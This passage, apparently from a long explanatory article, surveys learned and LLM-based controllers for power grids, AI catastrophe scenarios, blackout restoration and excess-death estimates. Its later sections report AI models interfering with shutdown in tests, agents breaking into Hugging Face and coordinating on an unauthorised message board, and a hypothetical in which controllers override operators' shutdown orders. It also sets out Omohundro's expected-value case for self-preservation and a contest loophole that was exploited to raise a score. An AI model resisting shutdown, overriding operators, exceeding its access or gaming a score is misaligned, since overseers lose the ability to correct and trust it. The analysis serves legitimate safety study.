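where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, usually just below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Suppose an agent earns one point for every step that a simulated grid survives, with 100 steps left and $\gamma$ set to 1 for simplicity. Doing nothing has a 10% chance of an immediate blackout, so it is worth 90 points on average. Rerouting power costs half a point and removes the danger, so it is worth 99.5. The agent learns this by causing many blackouts, which is why, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains, it cannot train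 on a physical grid.

### Learning to Run a Power Network

France's grid operator, RTE, started a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network to encourage this research. In the first contest, in 2019, agents had to run a simulated grid with 20 lines for several days in five-minute steps. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that reinforcement learning gave the best results on ten secret test scenarios. A winning team in 2020 had no background in power grids, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) found that every learned agent in the later 2020 contest also simulated its best candidate actions before choosing one, because the teams did not fully trust what the agents had learned.

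The 2026 contest used a larger grid, with 118 connection points, 186 lines and 62 generators. Each run lasted a simulated week. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, describe the rules:

- The controller receives the load on every line, the position of the switches, the generators' output, a forecast for the next hour and the dates of planned outages.
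- It can connect or disconnect lines, or split a substation into two separate parts, which changes how the current divides. It can also adjust generators, cut wind and solar output, and charge or discharge storage.
- In each of three regions, it may change one substation and one line per step, and must then leave that equipment alone for three steps.
- Simulated relays trip a line that stays overloaded for more than three steps, or at once if its load exceeds twice the limit.
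- Operating cost, including the cost of any blackout, makes up 80% of the score. The other 20% depends on how much of the available renewable energy the grid uses.

Such a controller's readings and goal both cover the whole grid, so its objective isn't local. It is closer to the central supervisor in the previous section than to a relay. Its task is difficult because it has so many choices. Even the 14-substation grid from 2019 allows 203 switching actions after duplicates are removed, which makes about 8.4 million sequences of three actions.

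### How well the controllers perform

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, compared several methods on that small grid, over runs of up to 28 days:

| Controller | Average share of the run survived |
|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, a basic learning method | 1.1% |
| Doing nothing | 10.5% |
| PPO, another learning method, adjusting generators | 20.7% |
| PPO, switching lines and substations | 40.3% |
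| The best version of PPO | 91.8% |
| Search through sequences of actions | 92.8% |
| The same search, with a reward only for survival | 98.4% |

The search method comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The choice of reward strongly affected the results, and a more elaborate reward that combined several goals lowered the average to about 56%. A version that searched without any learned guidance still survived for about 90% of the run, so much of the performance came from looking ahead in the simulator.

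Krame Kadurha and colleagues got a similar result on the larger grid. Their controller uses no learned decision rule. It generates candidate actions by standard engineering calculations, simulates the next ten minutes for each and chooses the cheapest safe one. It completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test. They had also tried learned components in three places, none of which brought a detectable benefit, and an agent that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. (They caution that this applies only to the models they tried.)

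The other 19 weeks, about one in 11, ended early. The contest is much harsher than normal operation, so this rate does not estimate how often a real grid would fail, but grid operators need far higher reliability. The same controller failed in 58 of 764 practice runs. In 51 of these, the simulation broke down, for example because no workable power flow existed. In the other seven, the generators could not make the changes needed to balance supply and demand.

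Krame Kadurha and colleagues also exploited a rule in the contest. The simulator attacks lines at random times, but it cancels an attack on a region if any of the region's target lines is already disconnected. Their controller therefore keeps one target line per region out of service when loads are low enough. In the practice runs, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed weeks from 679 to 706. They point out that on a real grid, an attacker could choose another line and benefit from the missing one. In this case people found the loophole and reported it, but a learning agent could find a similar one by trial and error, and its designers might notice only that the score had improved.

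A controller that succeeds in one competition may not do as well on another grid. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) criticises many methods for being partly tailored to a particular competition. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes a controller adapted from the 2023 competition winner as highly specialised for one set of actions.

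These controllers are also too slow to replace relays. The controller from the 2026 contest made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, which is fast enough for five-minute steps. Such a controller might have helped during the slow first hour of the 2003 blackout, but it would have had time for only one or two decisions once the fast phase began.

### Agents built on language models

A newer approach uses a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, to decide which engineering programs to run. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which examines a simulated grid with a fault, proposes a correction such as lowering a generator's output, applies it and recalculates the power flow. It repeats this for up to 50 rounds, stopping early if no line is overloaded and every voltage is within 5% of normal. Its test set contains 39 failures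 on grids with up to 57 connection points.

Designers generally use conventional software for the physics calculations. In *GridMind* (2025), the LLM's instructions forbid it to make up results and tell it to call a solver for every number. Other software then checks that the solver reached a valid answer. This check is a stronger safeguard than the instructions, because an LLM might not follow them.

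*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) tests whether such agents can carry out a complete security study. In its pilot, agents looked for pairs of outages that would overload a grid, with a limited number of detailed checks. A grid with 186 lines has 17,205 pairs, so an agent must choose which to check. The agents differed in whether they stopped too early, supported their claims with evidence and corrected the dangers they found. An agent that stops too early could report that a grid is secure when it has missed a pair that would overload it.

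In February 2026, *Grid-Mind* (2026) still described LLM agents for power-system operations as at an early stage. By July, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reported a shift from models that only analyse data towards agents that plan work and call tools. Both papers concern research systems, and all the experiments described above took place in simulators.

### Google's data-centre cooling

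The best-known learned controller in real infrastructure cools Google's data centres. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers, which staff then applied by hand. Google reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. By 2018, a newer version applied the settings itself. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how much energy different combinations of settings would use, and chose the one with the lowest predicted use within a set of safety limits. Google reported that this version saved about 12% on average when it started and about 30% after several months.

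Google limited the controller in several ways. The controller discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with enough confidence. It checked the remaining actions against limits set by the data centre's operators, and the local control system then checked them again. Operators could switch the controller off at any time, and the system would revert to the older rules. The operators also confined the controller to a narrower range than the equipment allowed, which gave up some of the possible savings.

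This arrangement resembles the safety filters in the previous section. It suits cooling well because sensors in the building can directly measure the main danger, overheating, and temperatures usually change slowly enough for the older controls to take over. Power plants in the Iberian blackout had no direct measurement of the danger to the grid.

Similar controllers now adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings. *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, a report by the research organisation RAND, models their effect on the grid using data from a very cold week in Europe. In the model, they more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. A second kind of AI, which moves electricity use to cheaper hours, improved reserves but had little effect on prices. These benefits depend on buildings not all reacting in the same way at once. If 10,000 buildings use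 the same controller and each moves 200 kW of demand to the same cheap half-hour, demand in that half-hour rises by 2,000 MW.

### RAND's simulation of AI adoption

In another RAND study, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) examined what happens as more grid participants adopt AI. They adapted an existing game with two types of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce and want to keep their costs low. Load aggregators, which buy power for groups of customers, decide how much to consume and benefit from consuming more. Every operator also pays a penalty when total supply and demand do not match.

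At each step, the game cuts some operators off from communication at random, then picks one operator to reconsider its choice. If that operator is still connected, it chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{T u(b)}},$$

where $u(a)$ is the benefit it expects and $T$ determines how reliably it picks the best option. Better actions are more likely, but poor ones remain possible. Operators with AI choose among all their possible actions. The others choose only among actions close to their current one, because Tapia and colleagues assume that people can judge small changes better or prefer to avoid large ones.

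Suppose, for example, that an operator can set its output anywhere from 0 to 100, its current output of 50 balances the system, and each unit away from 50 lowers $Tu$ by 0.1. An operator with the full range has a 12% chance of ending up more than 20 units away from 50, while one limited to changes of 5 units cannot move that far in one step. The next operator can correct a small mistake, but it may be unable to correct a large one or may make another.

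Tapia and colleagues gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 operators of each type and ran each case 50 times for 1,000 steps. They measured the total benefit to all operators, including the penalty for imbalance. The total is negative in these results, so values closer to zero are better.

| Operators with AI | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 of each type | A slow rise to about −15,000 |
| 3 of each type | A faster rise to about −16,000, then fairly stable |
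| 6, 10 or 12 of each type | A fast rise, but more runs then drift towards about −4.5 million as adoption grows |
| AI limited to nearby actions | A stable result of about −970,000 |

In the original game, no run that settled into the poor outcome recovered. Tapia and colleagues suggest that the gap between the good and poor outcomes may be the game's price of anarchy. Narrowing the AI operators' choices prevented the drift, but the final result was much worse than with low adoption. The researchers suggest that a somewhat wider range of choices might do better.

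They also tested AI that made decisions more often, lost communication less often or picked the best action more reliably, and none of these changes caused the drift. But they changed one ability at a time, so the main runs gave AI operators more options without making them better at choosing. An AI that is good enough to compare every option might also make fewer bad choices, and doubling $T$ in the example above cuts the chance of a large mistake from 12% to 1.6%.

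The study also tests only one algorithm in one game, and its model contains no overloaded lines or relays, so it cannot produce a physical cascade. RAND published the study as a working paper without formal peer review. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the original game. Their runs drifted away from a good outcome near zero that existed in their version but not in the original, so the drift could be a product of their implementation.

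RAND's public account overstates this evidence. It describes the game as a simulation of "a working power grid" and says that operators without AI struggled to respond to the others' unexpected moves. In the working paper, the same operators help steady the system because their mistakes are small. The result is better evidence for limiting sudden changes by any operator than for a danger specific to AI. The expert panel on the Iberian blackout made a similar recommendation for power plants without studying AI.

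### What AI does in control rooms

By late 2026, the public evidence showed AI mainly forecasting conditions and advising grid operators:

| Organisation | Use of AI | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | Forecasts and real-time recommendations | Operators |
| National Grid, a utility in New York and Massachusetts | Comparison of plans for storms, new connections and outages | Planners and operators |
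| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) | Tests of AI tools for emergencies | Researchers in a test control centre |

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) says AI can help operators make faster and better-informed decisions. National Grid's supplier, Air Space Intelligence (2026), says that its software generates and compares millions of scenarios by itself but delivers recommendations to staff. This claim comes from a company announcement of a new project, so it is evidence of what the software is for, not of how well it works.

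PNNL and Amazon Web Services are testing tools that combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of physics. The tools might, for example, suggest which lines to shut off during a wildfire. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, the aim is to "augment human oversight" without giving operators too much information. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy funded more research of this kind, including an "agentic grid engine" at EPRI for local networks. Hendrik Hamann, a scientist on a related project, says in POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that operators evaluate only a handful of the billions of situations they could face. Faster screening would help operators check combinations of failures without giving AI control of any switches.

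*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory review by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), is less reassuring about what utilities may already have bought. Stewart and colleagues write that a utility can acquire AI by building its own model, buying a tool that contains one, or installing devices with AI inside, such as smart meters. Smaller utilities often depend on suppliers and have little power to make them change a product. The review also lists fault isolation as a current use of AI, but does not specify whether the AI operates the switches or only locates the fault.

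None of these organisations describes a learned controller that operates a transmission grid without a person's approval. One may still exist, since utilities need not publish every use and may not know everything their suppliers' products contain. AI does act directly on the customer's side of the meter, in buildings and data centres, where grid operators have less authority.

### Official guidance

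The most detailed official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency, and it wrote the guidance with eight other agencies from seven countries in all. Operational technology means the equipment and software that control physical processes. The main recommendations are:

- Use AI only where established technology does not already meet the need.
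- Limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions.
- Set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control.
- Send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network.
- Require suppliers to disclose the AI in their products, and specify when operators can turn it off.
- Test AI away from live equipment first, and keep staff practised in working without it.

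CISA says that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can invent plausible but false information. It also warns that AI may increase the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly.

Human approval works for decisions that can wait a few minutes, but it would have been too slow for the last 26 seconds at San Onofre. Under this guidance, conventional relays and load shedding would still handle the fastest part of an emergency. Operators also need time to judge the AI's alarms. Suppose a detector checks 100,000 readings a day, of which 10 show real faults. If it finds all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the others, staff receive about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 100 is real.

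Fallback rules need coordination too. If many sites run the same model with the same threshold, an unusual day could make them all return to their older controls at once. The switch might be harmless, or it could suddenly change demand or generation, as the identical counters did at data centres in Virginia.

NERC has mostly written about the advantages of AI. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* focuses on how AI could support reliability. It was a response to questions from the Department of Energy following an executive order of October 2023. In a March 2026 talk, Texas RE (2026), the body that oversees NERC's standards in Texas, described AI as statistics and computing that support human decisions. Neither document sets limits on autonomous control.

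CISA's guidance is voluntary, and in September 2025 Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector. They propose matching the safeguards to the consequences of a mistake. An AI that writes customers' energy reports can work with little supervision, but one that operates protective equipment may need a conventional backup and defined conditions for manual control.

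## Scenarios of catastrophe from AI-run infrastructure, 2008 to 2026

Several scenarios in which AI-run infrastructure causes a catastrophe start with a learned controller that has no working fallback. Others start with AI systems in general and involve infrastructure only later. The people who proposed these scenarios disagree about whether a catastrophe requires the AI to resist its operators, or only to fail in the same way in many places at once.

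### Goals that favour staying switched on

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that even an AI with a harmless goal will tend to protect itself. He later condensed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). For example, a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is switched off.

The agent in the first section that kept a warehouse cold has the same incentive. Suppose it earns one point for each day that the warehouse stays cold. It expects to run for another 1,000 days, but there is a 1% chance that staff will switch it off for good tomorrow. That possibility costs it an expected

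$$0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10 \text{ points},$$

so it gains from any action that would prevent the shutdown and costs less than 10 points. The calculation would be the same for almost any long-term goal.

The argument assumes that the agent plans ahead, can predict its own shutdown and can do something about it. Omohundro describes such a system as foreseeing the consequences of its actions and choosing the actions most likely to meet its goals. The agent must also value the distant future, since one that counts only the next hour's points loses nothing if staff switch it off tomorrow. An agent that gets the same points after an authorised shutdown also gains nothing by resisting.

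Omohundro described the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a critical reply, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) reads him as claiming that a machine's goal will always justify the means. That is stronger than what he wrote, but the disagreement still depends on whether designers can reliably counteract the drives.

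### Correlated failure of automated systems

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a different danger in *What failure looks like* (2019). He imagines that companies, police forces and armies have handed much of their work to AI systems trained to score well on measurable targets. Some of these systems may really be seeking influence, because that aim would give them a good reason to perform well in training.

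In one scenario, the AI systems that run infrastructure behave as their owners expect in normal conditions. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes a few of them fail. Their failures enlarge the disturbance and push more systems outside the conditions they were trained in, so those fail too. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure.

Christiano's scenario combines two independent claims. The first is that systems trained on ordinary conditions could fail together in extraordinary ones without seeking influence, much as the South Australian wind turbines all reached the same preset limit in 2016. The second is that influence-seeking matters more after the failure. People can rebuild after an ordinary accident, but here they would also face capable systems that they probably couldn't remove.

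Christiano adds that if society deals well with small failures, it may get no medium-sized warning before a large one. The OPA model of blackouts had a similar result, but the cause there was a loss of spare capacity. In his story, people have too little evidence of danger to justify expensive precautions.

In the comments, Christiano wrote that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Wei Dai objected that AI could go wrong in so many ways that no single story is likely to cover most of the risk. Carl Shulman thought the intermediate stages were unstable, because people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to fix the rest, and people who had lost the ability to do so would soon lose control altogether.

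### Catastrophe without a culprit

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, also an AI safety researcher, describes several ways humanity could die out in which no machine is disloyal and no single person or machine is the cause. In the best known, companies automate their management one after another because those that hold out lose business. The automated companies come to trade mostly with each other, faster than people can follow, and form what Critch calls a production web. Each company meets its own targets, but together they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

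If a manager slowed one company down, its customers would move to the others, so replacing any one manager or AI changes little. The scenario assumes that machines can run whole supply chains, including mines and factories, and that governments fail to intervene for years. The harm builds up while everything still works, so the scenario is closer to Braess's drivers than to a blackout, and relays and load shedding provide little evidence for or against it.

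In February 2025, Lewis Hammond and more than 40 co-authors published a wider survey, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. It distinguishes three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may conflict, and agents may collude against people's interests. On a power grid, two controllers could fail to coordinate by each correcting the whole of the same error. Trading agents could learn to collude to keep electricity prices high without being instructed to.

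Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, consider that survey the closest to their own work and apply similar ideas to a smart grid. In their scenario, trading agents copy one another, collude on prices, cause chaotic price movements and develop their own ways of communicating. The scenario is hypothetical, reasoned from other research, and no operating grid has shown the whole pattern. Their introduction also suggests that a mistake in an AI-run grid could black out a wide area and bring society to a complete halt, which none of the blackouts since 1965 did.

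### Loss of control in degrees

Other work from this period separates failures by how bad they are. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the literature on loss of control and placed 12 published scenarios on two scales, severity and persistence. They distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
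- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and ends in human extinction.

A long blackout that operators eventually ended would belong in one of the first two groups. Stix and colleagues also argue that once people have given AI systems enough access to critical infrastructure, a "pure malfunction" could cause a serious loss of control, even if the AI doesn't have the wrong goals. They therefore want designers to check how a failure could spread between AI and other systems, and to give each AI only the permissions its task requires.

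They go further and conclude that society is highly likely to encounter a threat of this kind at some point. They base this on a theoretical model of growing access and recurring faults, and don't estimate the probability of any particular scenario.

In *Looking Forward*, a chapter on the reliability of AI agents, Xing and Lin (2025) similarly argue that developers may miss harmful interactions in testing, because no agent has a view of the whole system and some of these interactions appear only when many agents run together. They recommend redundancy, simpler fallback policies and ways to undo recent actions, but note that redundancy uses more computing power and energy. The backup should also run different software, as AT&T's failure in 1990 showed.

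### What AI agents have done in tests

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that several leading AI models had sometimes interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, some of them despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. The same year, the AI company Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional workplaces when they faced replacement. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

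Researchers disagree about what these results show. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined one of Palisade's cases and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear that the shutdown mattered more than the task, the model complied. Palisade found that clearer wording reduced the behaviour in some models but did not eliminate it in all. Models may also be repeating a familiar plot when a test resembles a story about a threatened machine.

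On a power grid, a controller that doesn't follow a shutdown order is dangerous whether the cause is confusion over priorities or a general tendency to resist shutdown. Both call for clearer instructions and a switch that the software can't override, but a general tendency to resist would also require changes in training.

An incident in July 2026 is better evidence about narrow goals. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve, and a program scored the answers. During the tests, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The research nonprofit METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

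OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but according to METR, about 1,200 of them shared information on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. This matters for infrastructure because separate copies of a controller reduce risk only if they fail independently.

The incident doesn't fit a simple drive for self-preservation. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes agents that wrote of "sacrificing" themselves for the benefit of the group. One first stalled, then apparently tried an experiment that would make it fail individually. Omohundro's logic could still apply if the agent's goal was the group's success, because such an agent would have reason to stay active only when that served the goal.

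METR's conclusion about the motive is provisional. The three investigators relied heavily on one of the models involved in the attack to read the records, and said they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave a personal judgement of the trend, writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

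Neither the shutdown tests nor the Hugging Face break-in is a case of an AI controller causing an infrastructure cascade.

### A chain from one fault to a catastrophe

Suppose that one supplier's learned controller manages heating at 20,000 large buildings in a cold region. A catastrophe could then develop as follows:

1. **A local fault.** A transmission line short-circuits, and relays isolate it correctly.
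2. **Similar controllers react alike.** The voltage dip is unlike anything in the controller's training data, so every building returns to its older control program at once. Each draws another 150 kilowatts, which adds 3,000 MW of demand within seconds. Frequency falls, generators trip and the region loses power.
3. **Spread to another infrastructure.** Gas compressors stop, so power stations that could have restarted have no fuel.
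4. **Blocked human intervention.** Operators order the buildings to stay off, but the controllers treat the order as a fault and override it. Few staff have recent practice in operating the equipment by hand.
5. **Failed restoration.** Whenever operators restore power to a district, its buildings all switch on their heating and the small restarted grid collapses again. Backup batteries run down in the meantime.

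| Link | Conventional equipment | AI controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Local fault | Observed many times | The same faults would occur |
| Similar controllers react alike | Observed in South Australia and Virginia | Argued; RAND simulated instability in a simplified game without power lines |
| Spread to another infrastructure | Observed in Texas in 2021 | Argued |
| Blocked human intervention | Observed, through lack of time or information | Resistance observed in tests of models, but only argued for infrastructure |
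| Failed restoration | Long delays observed, mainly after heavy physical damage | Argued |

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break the path to catastrophe into steps, from a first failure through its spread to the failure of intervention and recovery. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, so evidence for the early steps doesn't establish the later ones. They add that even an unprecedented disaster doesn't automatically imply extinction, because people live in many places and under different conditions.

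Multiplying the chances of the links can give false comfort, however. Suppose that after a fault each of the other four links has a one-in-ten chance. If they are independent, all four follow once in 10,000 faults. But suppose one fault in ten happens during extreme cold, when each link has a 70% chance, and at other times each has a chance of about 3.3%. Each link still has an average chance of one in ten, yet the probability of all four is now

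$$0.1 \times 0.7^4 + 0.9 \times 0.033^4 \approx 0.024,$$

or about one fault in 40. The numbers are invented, but the effect is real whenever the same conditions strain several safeguards. Christiano expected his correlated failure to begin in such a period.

### Restarting a dead grid

The last link is the one that would turn a blackout into something much worse. A dead grid is hard to restart because most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any. Operators rely on a few stations that can start without outside power, usually hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines. The procedure, called a black start, runs roughly as follows:

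1. Open circuit breakers across the dead area, so that the first power doesn't flow into everything at once.
2. Start one of the special stations and use it to energise a line to a larger one.
3. Start the larger station, and connect customers in small blocks to give it a steady load.
4. Build several such islands, match their frequency and voltage, and join them.

If a neighbouring grid still works, operators can instead extend its supply across the border, as Spain's did in 2025 after some of their own electrical islands failed.

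The blocks have to be small because a small grid has few generators to absorb a change. Governors typically let frequency fall by 5%, or 3 hertz on a 60-hertz grid, as a generator goes from no load to full load. With 200 MW of generators running, connecting 20 MW of customers lowers the frequency by 0.3 hertz. Connecting 100 MW lowers it by 1.5 hertz, which is enough to trigger load shedding again.

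If each step adds 10% to the size of the grid, going from 200 to 50,000 MW takes 58 steps. At ten minutes each, that is nearly ten hours, provided enough generators are ready and nothing trips. Customers also draw more than usual when their power returns, because heaters and refrigerators that normally run at different times all start together. A block that used 20 MW before the blackout might need 40 MW. Lightly loaded lines raise the voltage, so operators also have to absorb reactive power at every stage.

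Three problems could extend these outages from hours to weeks or months. The worst is damage to large transformers, because operators can't route power around a missing transformer if every route needs it, and by the mid-2020s some buyers were waiting more than two years for a new one. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, mentions a scenario in which disrupting nine transformers causes widespread outages. Such outages would last longer if the transformers were damaged rather than only disconnected, and if few spares were available.

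Backup power can also run out. In an outage, substations run their relays and circuit breakers on batteries, which commonly last around eight hours. After that, staff have to bring a generator or work the switches by hand. Hospitals and telephone exchanges often have diesel generators that last longer, but these need fuel deliveries, and many fuel depots need electricity for their pumps.

Loss of communications makes both problems harder to fix, because operators in the control centre can't see what has failed or direct the crews. If a restart needs ten hours and the batteries last for eight, crews have to do the last two hours of work without remote control. That work then takes longer, and more batteries run down. This loop may have slowed Italy's recovery in 2003. Utilities can break it fairly cheaply with larger batteries and private radio networks, whereas a stock of spare transformers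 is expensive.

### Deaths in New York and Puerto Rico

Official counts miss many deaths in long outages, because a death certificate may record a heart attack without mentioning that the outage had stopped the lift. Excess-death studies instead compare total deaths with the number expected for that time of year.

Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that New York City had about 90 excess deaths during the August 2003 blackout, compared with an official count of six. Deaths from accidents more than doubled, and deaths from disease rose by about a quarter.

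Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the utility needed about 11 months to reconnect the last customers. A study commissioned by the island's government estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February. Nishant Kishore and colleagues surveyed households and estimated 4,645 by the end of 2017 (range 793 to 8,498). The households went an average of 84 days without electricity, and about a third of the deaths they reported followed delayed or interrupted medical care.

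| | New York City, 2003 | Puerto Rico, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8 million | 3.3 million |
| Average time without power | About 1 day | 84 days |
| Person-days without power | 8 million | About 280 million |
| Excess deaths | About 90 | 2,975 or 4,645 |
| Deaths per million person-days | 11 | 11 or 17 |

The similar rates are partly a coincidence. The hurricane also destroyed homes and blocked roads, the Puerto Rican studies cover different periods, and New York's blackout happened during hot weather. The rate was probably higher in Texas in 2021 because of the cold. The figures still allow a rough estimate for much larger outages.

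### How large a loss counts as catastrophic

Definitions of a catastrophe vary widely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts in which either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion qualified. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

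The death and financial limits in that survey are very far apart. The February 2021 storm in Texas killed several hundred people and cost an estimated $80 billion to $130 billion, so it may have passed the financial limit. An expert could therefore expect a "catastrophe" of this kind without expecting mass deaths.

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research organisation GovAI, uses the same $100 billion and estimates that a blackout would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cost that much. That is 700 million person-days, at about $143 per person-day. The 2003 blackout provides a check on that figure. It mostly lasted a day or two and cost the US an estimated $100 to $250 for each of the roughly 40 million Americans affected.

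At New York's rate of 11 deaths per million person-days, the blackout in GovAI's scenario would kill about 8,000 people, making it one of the worst disasters in US history. For a million people to die at that rate, 100 million people would have to go without power for about two and a half years.

The rate would almost certainly rise in an outage that long. Puerto Rico received food, fuel and repair crews from outside, but a whole continent without power would get much less help. Water treatment and the production of medicines would also fail over a wider area. However, there is very little evidence to support estimates for such an outage. In 2008 William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic attack, told Congress that perhaps a tenth of Americans could survive a lasting loss of infrastructure. He was comparing the country with an earlier rural economy, and did not model deaths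 in blackouts.

Estimated financial losses are higher in other models. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, estimated that an attack on generators that left 93 million people in the eastern United States without power would cause a loss of $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. Lloyd's assumed that some areas would be without power for weeks and counted losses throughout the economy, so its figures don't necessarily conflict with GovAI's.

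Both scenarios begin with a deliberate attack, not an accidental controller failure. GovAI found no single technical obstacle to a $100 billion attack. The main difficulty is organisational, because attackers would have to coordinate different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets and keep the power off. Such an attack would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. GovAI considers a $10 billion attack much easier, and a more useful threshold for deciding when an AI needs extra safeguards.

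An accident would avoid part of that difficulty, because one faulty update can reach thousands of sites without anyone coordinating it. But no attacker would adapt and strike again during the repairs. Engineers could disconnect the faulty software once they found it, though the controllers might resist or might already have damaged the equipment.

### Whether grids would recover anyway

Sceptics can point to sixty years of blackouts in which grids broke up, shut down and came back. Splitting into islands saved the area around Massena from the 1965 blackout. Relays usually disconnect equipment before it is damaged, so most of it still works when operators restart the grid. Even the Iberian blackout was over in less than 16 hours. On this view, an AI that tripped every generator in a region would cause a costly day of disruption but little lasting harm.

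AI may also speed up recovery. *AI for the Grid*, from the US research institute CSIS, argues that AI tools can turn large amounts of data into decisions that keep a grid stable and restore service quickly after an outage. Better demand forecasts would also help operators judge how many customers each restarted island could supply. The benefit depends on the tools and their data still being available when much of the grid is without power.

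The sceptics' argument is strong for a single region with working neighbours but weaker for a fault in software that several grids share. The three main grids in the continental United States do not run in step, so a fall in frequency can't spread from one to another, but one software supplier may serve all three. If the same update failed everywhere, operators would have fewer live neighbours to restart from, and regions across the country would need the same repair crews and spare transformers.

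The speed of AI controllers would matter most in the slow phase of a blackout, such as the first hour of the 2003 blackout, because relays already act faster than people in the final seconds. If AI controllers adjusted thousands of devices during such an hour, the grid might change before operators finished studying it, although fast automation could equally relieve the overloaded lines in time.

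In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators lose manual skill because automation takes over the routine work that kept them in practice and leaves them the rare, difficult cases. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. The electricity companies sent staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand and restored supply within about six hours. They could do this because the substations still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them.
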